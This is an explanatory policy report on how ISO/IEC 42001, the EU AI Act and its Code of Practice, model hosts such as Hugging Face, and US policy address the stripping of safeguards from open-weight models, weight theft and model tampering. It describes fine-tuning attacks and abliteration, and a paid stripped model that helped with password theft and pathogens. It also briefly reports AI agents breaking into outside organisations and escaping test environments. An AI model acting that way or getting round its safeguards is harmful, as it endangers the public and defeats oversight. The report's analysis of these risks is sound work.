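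ISO/IEC 27001 is the more relevant certificate for theft, provided that its scope includes the place where the weights are kept. Neither certificate helps against what a thief does with stolen weights. A company can combine the security measures with the supplier and verification controls to catch both a swapped model file and a change in behaviour that a supplier introduced.

The controls on resources and responsible use give a company a reasonable way to deal with an employee who brings in a stripped model. The company can keep an inventory, require approval for new models and check that people comply. An auditor who finds an unapproved model on a company server has clear evidence that the management system isn't working.

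A person who removes a model's safeguards at home has no management system to audit, so ISO/IEC 42001 can cover case A only through the developer who published the weights. The standard has an advantage over MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list here because it requires a certified developer to consider harm to society from foreseeable misuse. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already in circulation, so a developer of an open-weight model could hardly call such removal unforeseeable. The standard also defines interested parties broadly enough to include anyone a decision can affect, such as the targets of a fraud planned with the model.

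An auditor could reasonably ask a developer that publishes its model's weights what the model can do once its refusals are removed, and how the developer decided that publishing was acceptable. The developer would need an answer, but the standard doesn't require the answer to come from a tampering test. The standard also lets the developer accept the risk on behalf of people who will never see the assessment.

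## What does the EU AI Act require of developers who publish model weights?

The EU AI Act allows developers to publish model weights, and it gives them few safety duties unless training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations). Above that threshold, a developer must test the model, reduce any large-scale risks it could pose and protect its weights from theft until publication. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and it mentions fine-tuning attacks and the removal of guardrails. But the duties fall on the developer, mostly before release, and the Act does very little about someone who removes the guardrails from a downloaded model.

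The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a finished product, such as software that sorts job applications, and its rules depend on its purpose. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and form part of many systems. Its developer, whom the Act calls the provider, has duties regardless of what those systems are for. Article 15 applies to systems, and Articles 53 and 55 apply to models.

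### Article 15 and high-risk systems

Among the systems the Act permits, the strictest rules apply to those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It also names several kinds of attack that are specific to AI, and safeguard removal fits them only in part:

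| Attack named in Article 15 | What it means | Does safeguard removal fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the data a system learns from | Only if someone slips harmful examples into the provider's own training data |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating a ready-trained component that the provider builds on | Yes, if someone strips the model before the provider uses it |
| Adversarial examples | Inputs designed to make the model go wrong | No, because the attacker changes the weights and not the input |
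| Confidentiality attacks | Obtaining information that should stay secret | No, though theft of the weights arguably does |

Suppose a bank uses an open-weight model to assess loan applications, and an intruder edits the weights to favour certain applicants. The edit may not exactly match any of the four named attacks, but Article 15's general duty covers it because an unauthorised person has changed the system's outputs. If a fraudster instead downloads the same model, removes its safeguards and uses it to write scam emails, Article 15 doesn't apply, because the fraudster is entitled to change that copy and writing emails isn't a high-risk use.

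It doesn't yet protect the bank either, because the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the high-risk rules. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a Commission announcement that the rules for certain high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is now consulting on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect people's rights, a related duty that starts on 2 December 2027.

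### Article 53 and the open-source exemption

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of all sizes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers use about that much computing to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model that can only play chess doesn't count, however much computing its training took.

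The provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation that the authorities can ask for, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, and the freedom to modify it also makes it possible to remove its safeguards. The developer can't charge for the model, and must publish the weights along with information about its architecture and use.

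Even without the exemption, the required documentation would include little about safeguard removal. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a standard form that developers can use. The form covers the licence, architecture, intended uses, training data and energy consumption, but has no heading for how well the model's refusals withstand tampering. A company could receive the completed form and still not know that an hour of fine-tuning would remove those refusals. Article 53 does not require a developer to attack its own model, or even to train it to refuse.

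### The systemic-risk threshold

The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk.

For a conventional language model, researchers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

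training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The formula gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the version with 70 billion parameters, which is below the threshold, and about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the version with 405 billion, which is well above it.

| Training compute | Usual status | Duties if the model qualifies as open-source |
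|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | None under Articles 53 and 55 |
| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model | Copyright policy and summary of training content |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Everything in Articles 53 and 55 |

Computing power is easy to estimate, but it is only loosely related to what a stripped model could do. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities. A developer could remove virology from the training data and barely change the computing power used. A smaller model trained on detailed material about weapons might be more dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can contest its classification.

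The threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who drafted the safety part of the code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of their text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures other than computing power.

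### Article 55 and the code of practice

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model, and it must report serious incidents. It must also adequately protect the model and the hardware that holds it against cyberattack.

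The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*).

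Under the safety chapter, a signatory identifies the systemic risks from its model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large groups of people or powerful decision-makers. If the risks aren't acceptable, the signatory must add protections and repeat the process. Measure 4.2 allows it to release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

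The company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, much as it would under ISO/IEC 42001, but the Code gives it less freedom. The criteria for the four listed risks must include measurable levels of capability, and the company must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also leave a safety margin in case someone gets around its safeguards or switches them off.

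Appendix 1.3.3 of the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk, including "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and the way a developer releases and distributes its model. The first covers removal by any method, including abliteration and fine-tuning. It also has a basis in recital 110 of the Act, part of the introductory text that explains the law's aims, which mentions "the potential to remove guardrails" as an influence on systemic risk.

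### Do developers have to test a model without its safeguards?

Developers that sign the Code and publish the weights of a systemic-risk model do have to, on any natural reading. Several provisions point the same way:

- Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The developer must take account of "the model's release and distribution strategy".
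- Appendix 3.3 requires tests of how well the safeguards work under the same kinds of pressure.
- Appendix 3.2 requires testers to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors". Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, and the appendix mentions fine-tuning as one way to do it.
- Appendix 3.4 requires the developer to give testers access to the version with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as one trained to help with any request.
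- Measure 7.3 requires a report to the AI Office that compares the risks with the safeguards in place and "with the model fully elicited".

The comparison in Measure 7.3 is similar to the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured. Under the Code, the AI Office would see the results, but the public might see only a summary.

Fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking are only examples, joined by "or", so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to run tampering tests. That would be reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, it is hard to reconcile with the duties to consider how the model will be released and to match what misusers can do, because testers limited to prompts can do less than the misusers they are meant to represent.

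Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test a safeguard only as thoroughly as their reliance on it demands. If a developer assumes that users will remove a model's refusals, tests the model without them and finds the risk acceptable, it has little reason to measure how many steps of fine-tuning the refusals survive. But a developer that relies on the refusals to justify release would have to show that they withstand fine-tuning, and outside tests of existing methods suggest that it would probably fail.

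The Code is less helpful about what such a developer should do next. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safeguards. Two of them, filtering inputs and outputs and training the model to refuse requests, do little against someone who has the weights. Filtering the training data could still help, but the Code illustrates this with data that teaches a model to misrepresent its reasoning, not data that contains dangerous knowledge. The most relevant example is staged access, which may include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". This gives the developer time to watch how people use the hosted version, but it offers no protection once the weights are released.

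The Code also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. These rules make it harder for a company to test its model only against attacks it was built to resist.

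### Guarding weights that the developer plans to give away

Commitment 6 of the Code, on theft, requires each signatory to decide which attackers it needs to keep out. These must include insiders and a capable criminal group, which the Code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

Appendix 4 lists the protections. The company must keep a register of every device that stores a copy of the weights, set up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. It must limit who can access the weights, check those people's backgrounds, and isolate the model so that it can't copy itself out. It must also test these defences, for example by paying people to attack them. A company may instead use other measures that achieve the same ends.

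These requirements apply to a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A developer could therefore spend millions protecting a model's weights from a team of ten thieves and lawfully publish them the next day. Anyone who downloaded the weights could then remove the model's safeguards and misuse it, just as the thieves could have.

The security rules serve a purpose even when a developer plans to publish the weights. Before publishing, the developer has to assess the risks, and it can still filter the data, retrain the model or cancel the release. If someone steals the unfinished model, the developer loses those options. After publication, the weights are no longer secret, so they don't need protection from theft.

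The explanation holds only if developers take publication as seriously as theft. If a company concludes that a stolen copy would create an unacceptable risk of biological attack, it can't consistently call the risk from publishing the same weights acceptable, because publication reaches many more potential misusers than a single theft would. Publication has benefits that theft lacks, such as outside research and wider competition, but they don't make the misuse less harmful. The Code doesn't spell out this comparison, and the AI Office could usefully ask for it whenever a company decides to publish a model it has been guarding.

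Commitment 6 exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is reasonable, because a thief could simply download the better one. But it also means that one developer can lower the security requirements for others by publishing a more capable model. Moonshot isn't a signatory, but its release of K3.1 Pro gave signatories a possible argument for relaxing security on any weaker model they hold. AISI found K3.1 Pro comparable to a leading closed model on its newest cyber tests. The Code also doesn't explain how to compare models when one is worse at hacking but better at biology.

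An intruder who takes over a developer's account on a model repository could replace the published weights with altered ones. This attack becomes possible only once the weights are public, which is when the Commitment 6 duties end. Even before then, Appendix 4 focuses on access and copying and doesn't mention signing the weights so that users can recognise the original. Article 55's cybersecurity duty doesn't end at publication, so a developer that did nothing about a hijacked download page might comply with the Code and still break the law.

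### Does the Act reach safeguard removal?

If criminals used a frontier model with its safeguards removed to attack hospitals across Europe, and the Commission opened a case against the company that published the weights, it could start from the recitals. Recital 110 refers to removed guardrails, and recital 115 mentions "circumvention of safety measures" among the things that cybersecurity protection should consider. Article 55 covers risks from the use of a model and doesn't limit this to use by its developer. The Code was written on the understanding that this duty includes fine-tuning attacks, and the Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply. Since people routinely remove safeguards from open-weight models, the company could hardly claim that it didn't foresee the risk.

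The company would reply that recitals help to interpret a law but impose no duties, and that the articles never mention removing safeguards. It could also argue that by ending the open-source exemption for systemic-risk models in Article 53, lawmakers accepted that such open models would exist and gave their developers extra duties instead of banning them. Nobody knows how to build safeguards that can't be removed, so if Article 55 required them, no developer could publish a frontier model. The company might add that the risk wasn't systemic, since that term covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and similar models were already available.

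Each side seems partly right. On the most defensible reading, the Act doesn't require irremovable safeguards, as the company argues, but developers of the most advanced open-weight models must still plan for people removing them. A developer can comply by testing the model with its safeguards removed and showing that publishing it creates an acceptable risk, or by keeping the weights private if it can't show this. The argument about similar models helps only a developer that has actually compared its model with them. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

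Neither reading covers someone who strips a model for private use. The Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use of AI systems from the duties it places on users, and someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties mainly if they use a great deal of computing power, which stripping doesn't need. The clearest exception is a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, including "nudification" apps. The ban doesn't depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, so it could apply to someone who strips a small image model and offers it for this purpose.

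### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline covers the Llama 3 models, but the developer of a model released in autumn 2026 has to comply from the day of release.

Only the Commission enforces these rules. It can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

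The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, didn't say which companies had received them.

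Since then, most public attention has gone to AI agents that broke into outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details. These cases involve models running under their developers' control, so they won't settle what the Act requires when someone else removes a published model's safeguards.

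In the same month, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond requesting information, by evaluating models and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market. According to Uuk's summary of their open letter, the signatories also warned that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check these declarations. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts behind the Code's safety chapter had backed a call for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Running a convincing tampering test on a model with trillions of parameters takes specialists and a lot of hardware, so a small team will probably have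 to rely on developers' own results for most models.

The Code also has less influence over open-weight developers than over closed ones. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM among the signatories, and all of them have published the weights of some models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. As of September 2026, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi appear in most of the safeguard-removal experiments described earlier.

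Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey Article 55 if they offer a systemic-risk model in the EU. But the Commission can't hold them to the Code's specific measures, so it would have to argue from the Act's general wording that they should have tested a stripped version. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta still declined to sign.

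The Commission's strongest power, taking a model off the market, is least effective once the weights are published. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. This could cut off every EU user of a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it could close the official download page without removing existing copies. Fines can still punish the developer and deter others, but the Commission has to act before publication to keep dangerous weights out of circulation.

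Signatories to the Code must normally send the AI Office their safety report by the time they release a model. But if the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report explaining why it is going ahead and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. A signatory that published its weights as soon after launch as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro could therefore do so before the Office had seen the full test results.

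### Three cases

The table applies the five degrees of coverage to three cases. In case A, a person privately uses a stripped model. In case C, an intruder alters a company's model. In case D, an intruder steals a closed model's weights. The entries for A and D assume a systemic-risk model whose developer has signed the Code.

| Case | Named? | Own entry? | Countermeasure that works? | Tested for? | Enforced? |
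|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, in a recital and the Code | Yes, as a source of risk in the Code | None specified, but the developer may have to withhold the weights | Yes, before release | Possible against the developer, not the private user |
| C | Yes, in Article 15 | Partly, as model poisoning | Required for high-risk systems, but not specified | Not specifically | From December 2027 at the earliest for high-risk systems |
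| D | Yes, in the Code | Yes, in Commitment 6 | Yes, before the theft | Yes, through attacks on the company's defences | Possible against the developer |

The Code goes further on case A than the threat taxonomies or ISO/IEC 42001, because it expects developers to find out what a model can do without its safeguards and to base their release decision on what they find. For an open-weight model below the threshold, the first four answers in that row would be no, apart from the mention in the recital.

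Some duties continue after a theft or a release. A signatory that learns of a theft of its weights must report it within five days. If it learns that its model contributed to someone's death, even indirectly, it must send an initial report within ten days. It can analyze the causes, including any safeguards that someone circumvented, in a later report. In case A, such incidents are hard to detect. The Code suggests watching software repositories, public forums and social media for signs of misuse, but a developer has no logs from a stripped model on a private computer, and may learn of the model's part in a crime only from the police.

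## Who is responsible when someone strips, hosts or sells a modified model?

Often nobody is responsible, at least until someone uses the stripped model to commit a crime. In the EU, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using an enormous amount of computing power, and removing safeguards takes hardly any. In the United States, no federal rule requires safeguards. The companies that host stripped models or sell access to them are much easier to find than the people who use them, but so far they have largely set their own rules.

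### The one-third test

The AI Act leaves it unclear when changing someone else's general-purpose model makes a person responsible for the result. The European Commission tried to settle this in its July 2025 guidelines, under which a downstream modifier becomes a provider if the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

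According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, a modifier who passes the test takes on the duties in Article 53, limited to the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

The usual formula for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) shows how far safeguard removal is from the mark. Take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

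| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| The one-third mark | 6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 6 × 70 billion × 10 million | 4.2 × 10^18 |

The fine-tuning run falls short by a factor of 500,000. Ten million tokens, roughly the text of a hundred books, is also a generous allowance, since removing refusals can take far fewer. Direct editing involves no training, so its count is close to zero.

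The size of the model doesn't matter, because the number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out. A modifier reaches the threshold only by training on a third as many tokens as the developer did, which is 5 trillion in this example. Orrick points out that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up. That could matter to a company that retrains a model every month, but it makes no difference to someone who strips a model once.

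The Commission had good reason to set a high threshold, because thousands of businesses fine-tune models for ordinary purposes and few of them could do the work that the Act demands of a developer. The amount of computing power used also shows fairly well whether a modifier has added major new abilities. But it is a poor guide to whether they have removed refusals, which takes far less computing power than adding knowledge.

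### Can a cheap change still be significant?

The one-third mark is only an indicator, so the Commission could still find that a modification using less compute was significant. Stripping doesn't make a model more general, since the model handles the same range of tasks as before. It also barely changes the model's capabilities, if "capabilities" means what the model knows and can do. The remaining criterion, systemic risk, fits better because the Act's recitals mention the removal of guardrails as a factor.

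However, the code of practice expects the developer of an advanced open-weight model to assess it with its safeguards removed. If the developer has done so, the original model's assessed risk already includes the danger from stripped copies, and someone who strips a copy can argue that they added no risk the developer hadn't counted. That argument would be weaker if the developer had relied on the model's refusals to justify releasing it. Whether the modifier becomes a provider might therefore depend on the developer's paperwork, which the modifier may never have seen.

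The argument mostly fails for models below the systemic-risk threshold, because the Act reserves "systemic risk" for the most advanced models. Even if it succeeded, a person who publishes a stripped small model for free under an open licence would only have to provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and someone who had edited the weights directly would have no training content to summarise. The classification has significant consequences only for stripped versions of the most advanced models, whose modifiers would have to assess and reduce the risk. They could probably do that only by restoring the refusals or withdrawing the model.

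*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a commentary by compliance professionals, also argues that the threshold may miss modifications that need little computing power but substantially change a model's risks. It reports that people raised this during the public consultation and that the AI Office acknowledged it. The Commission kept the threshold anyway and expects only a few modifiers to become providers for now.

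### A test based on risk

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, who studies operations management, propose an alternative that keeps a compute threshold but combines it with "consequence scanning". This is a structured check on whether the modification introduces a risk or worsens an existing one.

Their argument starts from a gap in the EU AI Act. Article 25 sets out when someone who modifies a system becomes its provider, but it covers high-risk systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models. Only recital 109 discusses fine-tuning a general-purpose model, and it can be read in two ways. It may limit the original developer's duties when it changes its own model, or it may mean that anyone who changes a model can become a provider, with duties limited to that change.

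Hacker and Holweg defend the second reading with the example of an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If only original developers can be providers, Article 55 doesn't bind the organisation, and it doesn't bind the developer for the change either, since the developer had no part in it. The rules for users of high-risk systems don't apply, because a chatbot isn't a high-risk system. Nobody would then have to run a safety evaluation on a model that is plainly more dangerous than before. Hacker and Holweg accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

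The hateful chatbot resembles a stripped model because a small amount of training makes the model riskier without making it more capable. According to Endal and colleagues, Hacker and Holweg also count jailbreaking through "parameter manipulation" as a substantial modification, so abliteration would count as well as fine-tuning.

A risk-based test suits safeguard removal much better than a compute-based one, but it is less predictable. A company can estimate how much computing it used, but it may not know that training a model on old customer letters weakened the refusals, so it might become a provider by accident. Hacker and Holweg partly address this by proposing to divide the testing. The developer would test the original model under standard conditions, and the modifier would test the changed model in the setting where it will be used. They also propose simpler procedures for small firms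 and a database of models and modifications. The database would help companies trace what they had downloaded, provided the last person to alter it had registered the change, which people who strip models for criminal purposes presumably wouldn't do.

### Who answers for changes below the mark?

The guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a modification that is too small to make the modifier a new provider. Orrick infers from this that the original developer is. That would be strange for safeguard removal, because the developer didn't make the change, can't reverse it and may never hear of it, since the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the developer anything.

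Orrick recommends that developers deal with this by contract. A licence could require the modifier to report changes, allow audits and cover any fines. Companies that negotiate a licence can agree to such terms, but a developer can't audit an anonymous person who downloaded a file.

Open-source licences leave even less room to forbid stripping. To keep the Act's exemption, a developer must let people modify the model freely, although the Commission accepts reasonable safety terms that restrict its use in dangerous areas. A clause against using the model to plan attacks would probably be acceptable, but one against removing refusals restricts modification itself, so the developer might lose the exemption. Developers of systemic-risk models don't get the exemption anyway, so they could forbid stripping and lose nothing under this part of the Act.

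Orrick notes that a modifier may also become responsible by putting the changed model on the market under their own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg argue for a similar rule, by analogy with the Act's rule on rebranding high-risk systems. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company becomes a provider if it offers its staff "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it picks a fanciful name like "UnicornGPT". People who publish stripped models often put their own brand on them, so a naming rule could cover some who escape the compute test. But the rule is easy to avoid, and a model's name has nothing to do with how dangerous it is.

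### The repository

Someone who strips a model's safeguards at home can affect many more people by publishing it, which usually requires a host. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The count relies on uploaders' own tags, so it misses untagged stripped models, and it probably includes many copies of the same model in different formats. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, so the tagged ones make up about 0.3 percent, few enough for a company to review.

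It is unclear whether Hugging Face's rules forbid stripped models. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, an entry on a site that tracks platforms' terms, quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The policy also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code. A stripped model will write malicious code if someone asks, but so will some unaltered models. The publisher of a stripped model can say that they designed it to stop refusing and let users decide what to do with it.

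In practice, Hugging Face seems to consider a model's advertised purpose when deciding whether to remove it. In early October, it took down a model with a name indicating that it was for offensive cyber use. The model was a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other stripped models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. Other publishers continued to advertise models for attacks, and one described tests in which its model had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the rest. If the company judges models by their descriptions, an uploader can comply by rewriting the description without changing the weights.

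The principle behind the policy may be part of the explanation. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes the policy as built around consent, both to what users see and to how the site's content represents people. That principle works well for a model that makes fake nude pictures of a real person, who has obviously not agreed to them. It is little help with a stripped language model, because the person downloading it has consented to what it produces, and the victim of a later fraud isn't represented in the model.

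According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face can act without a new rule because another clause lets it restrict content case by case, even when the content doesn't clearly break a listed prohibition. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* also quotes a duty on uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals seems to do the opposite, since stripped models readily answered terrorism-related requests in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. However, the ConductAtlas index links a clause of this kind to Australian users, so the duty may not apply to everyone.

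Enforcement depends heavily on complaints. Hugging Face's *Moderation* says that users who report a repository choose a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and that the report opens a public discussion. This is transparent, but it may discourage people from reporting a publisher who sells attack tools. The site also scans automatically for malicious code, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, but a stripped model contains none.

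GitHub, the largest host of ordinary software, faces the same problem with hacking tools and has a more explicit rule. It allows "dual-use" material for research into malware and exploits, assumes people post it with good intentions, and may restrict access in rare cases of widespread abuse. Hugging Face could adopt a similar rule for stripped models, perhaps with identity checks for the most capable ones. But this approach relies on noticing the abuse, which is hard when people run the model privately.

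People who know the technique well disagree about whether hosts should carry these models. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 paper laid the groundwork for abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals can strip a model themselves but distinguished that from unrestricted distribution to everybody. That distinction seems right, since far more people can download a file than can modify one.

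A ban by a single host may be less effective if another large host accepts the same models. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai's users organised to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. The models stayed available because Hugging Face accepted them and because Civitai gave uploaders notice before deleting them. If both sites had refused the models, the users would probably have had to use a more obscure site.

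### Selling access

Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up named after the stripping technique, sells subscriptions to stripped models. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that its version of GLM-5.3 went on sale at the end of August 2026. The price was $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). The company says that it serves security teams and developers whose legitimate work other models refuse. In October, it added a cheaper service based on a DeepSeek model. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026) also describes a test by the news site TechCrunch, in which the company's AI agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help grow a dangerous pathogen.

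The need for hardware is one of the few practical obstacles to misusing a frontier open-weight model. The subscription removes that obstacle because a company runs the model for anyone with a payment card.

A seller has controls that are missing when someone runs a stripped model at home. It knows who pays, and it can filter requests and answers or close an account. A spokesperson for the start-up told Wright that its models already refuse to produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. So the company can restrict what its models do, and if TechCrunch's test is typical, it has chosen to allow requests about pathogens. It could also check that customers who want help with hacking work in security. Instead, it advertises that it keeps no record of inputs and outputs, which protects honest customers' privacy but would make a criminal customer much harder to investigate.

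If a seller like this offered its service in the EU, it would legally be the provider of an AI system. Hacker and Holweg explain that a firm that builds a system on someone else's model mainly owes transparency to users and basic AI training for its staff, unless the system has a high-risk or prohibited use. The heavier duties for models would apply only if the Commission treated the stripping as significant or accepted the argument about branding, which clearly fits a company that names its models after itself.

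Sellers may be easier to hold liable for damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer. The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would cover the subscription business but not a hobbyist who uploads a stripped model for free. The Directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

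Showing that the modification caused the problem would be fairly simple. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original model so that investigators can repeat a request on both versions. If the original refuses and the stripped version answers, whoever stripped it is responsible. Two other parts of a claim look much harder. A victim would have to persuade a court that a model is defective when it does what its seller advertised, and that the seller should pay for harm a criminal chose to cause.

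### The American position

Hugging Face and the start-up are both American, so US rules matter more to them than the AI Act does. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, federal review is voluntary. In August, the Trump administration introduced a framework that lets the largest American developers submit new models for a government safety check before release. Wright reports that all open-source models are exempt, that the government hasn't published details of the check, and that no other federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards.

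Open-weight releases therefore appear to fall outside the review. This is uncertain because "open source", strictly defined, excludes models whose licences restrict their use. If the administration uses the term loosely, as most people do, any model with published weights is exempt. The exemption is odd, since a check before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

Ending the exemption wouldn't do much about the models that people are stripping now. GLM-5.3, Kimi and DeepSeek come from Chinese developers, and a review of American developers wouldn't cover them. Checking a model before release also puts no duty on the people who later modify, host or sell it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "alarming" that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Those are the businesses that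 Congress could regulate most directly. Criminal law applies to a customer who uses a stripped model to break into a computer, but only after the harm has occurred.

Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, cites reports from July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the domestic use of Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, responded with an open letter defending open weights. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. On September 29, technology executives signed a document at the White House agreeing that AI companies should "self-police". President Trump reportedly described the document as "morally binding".

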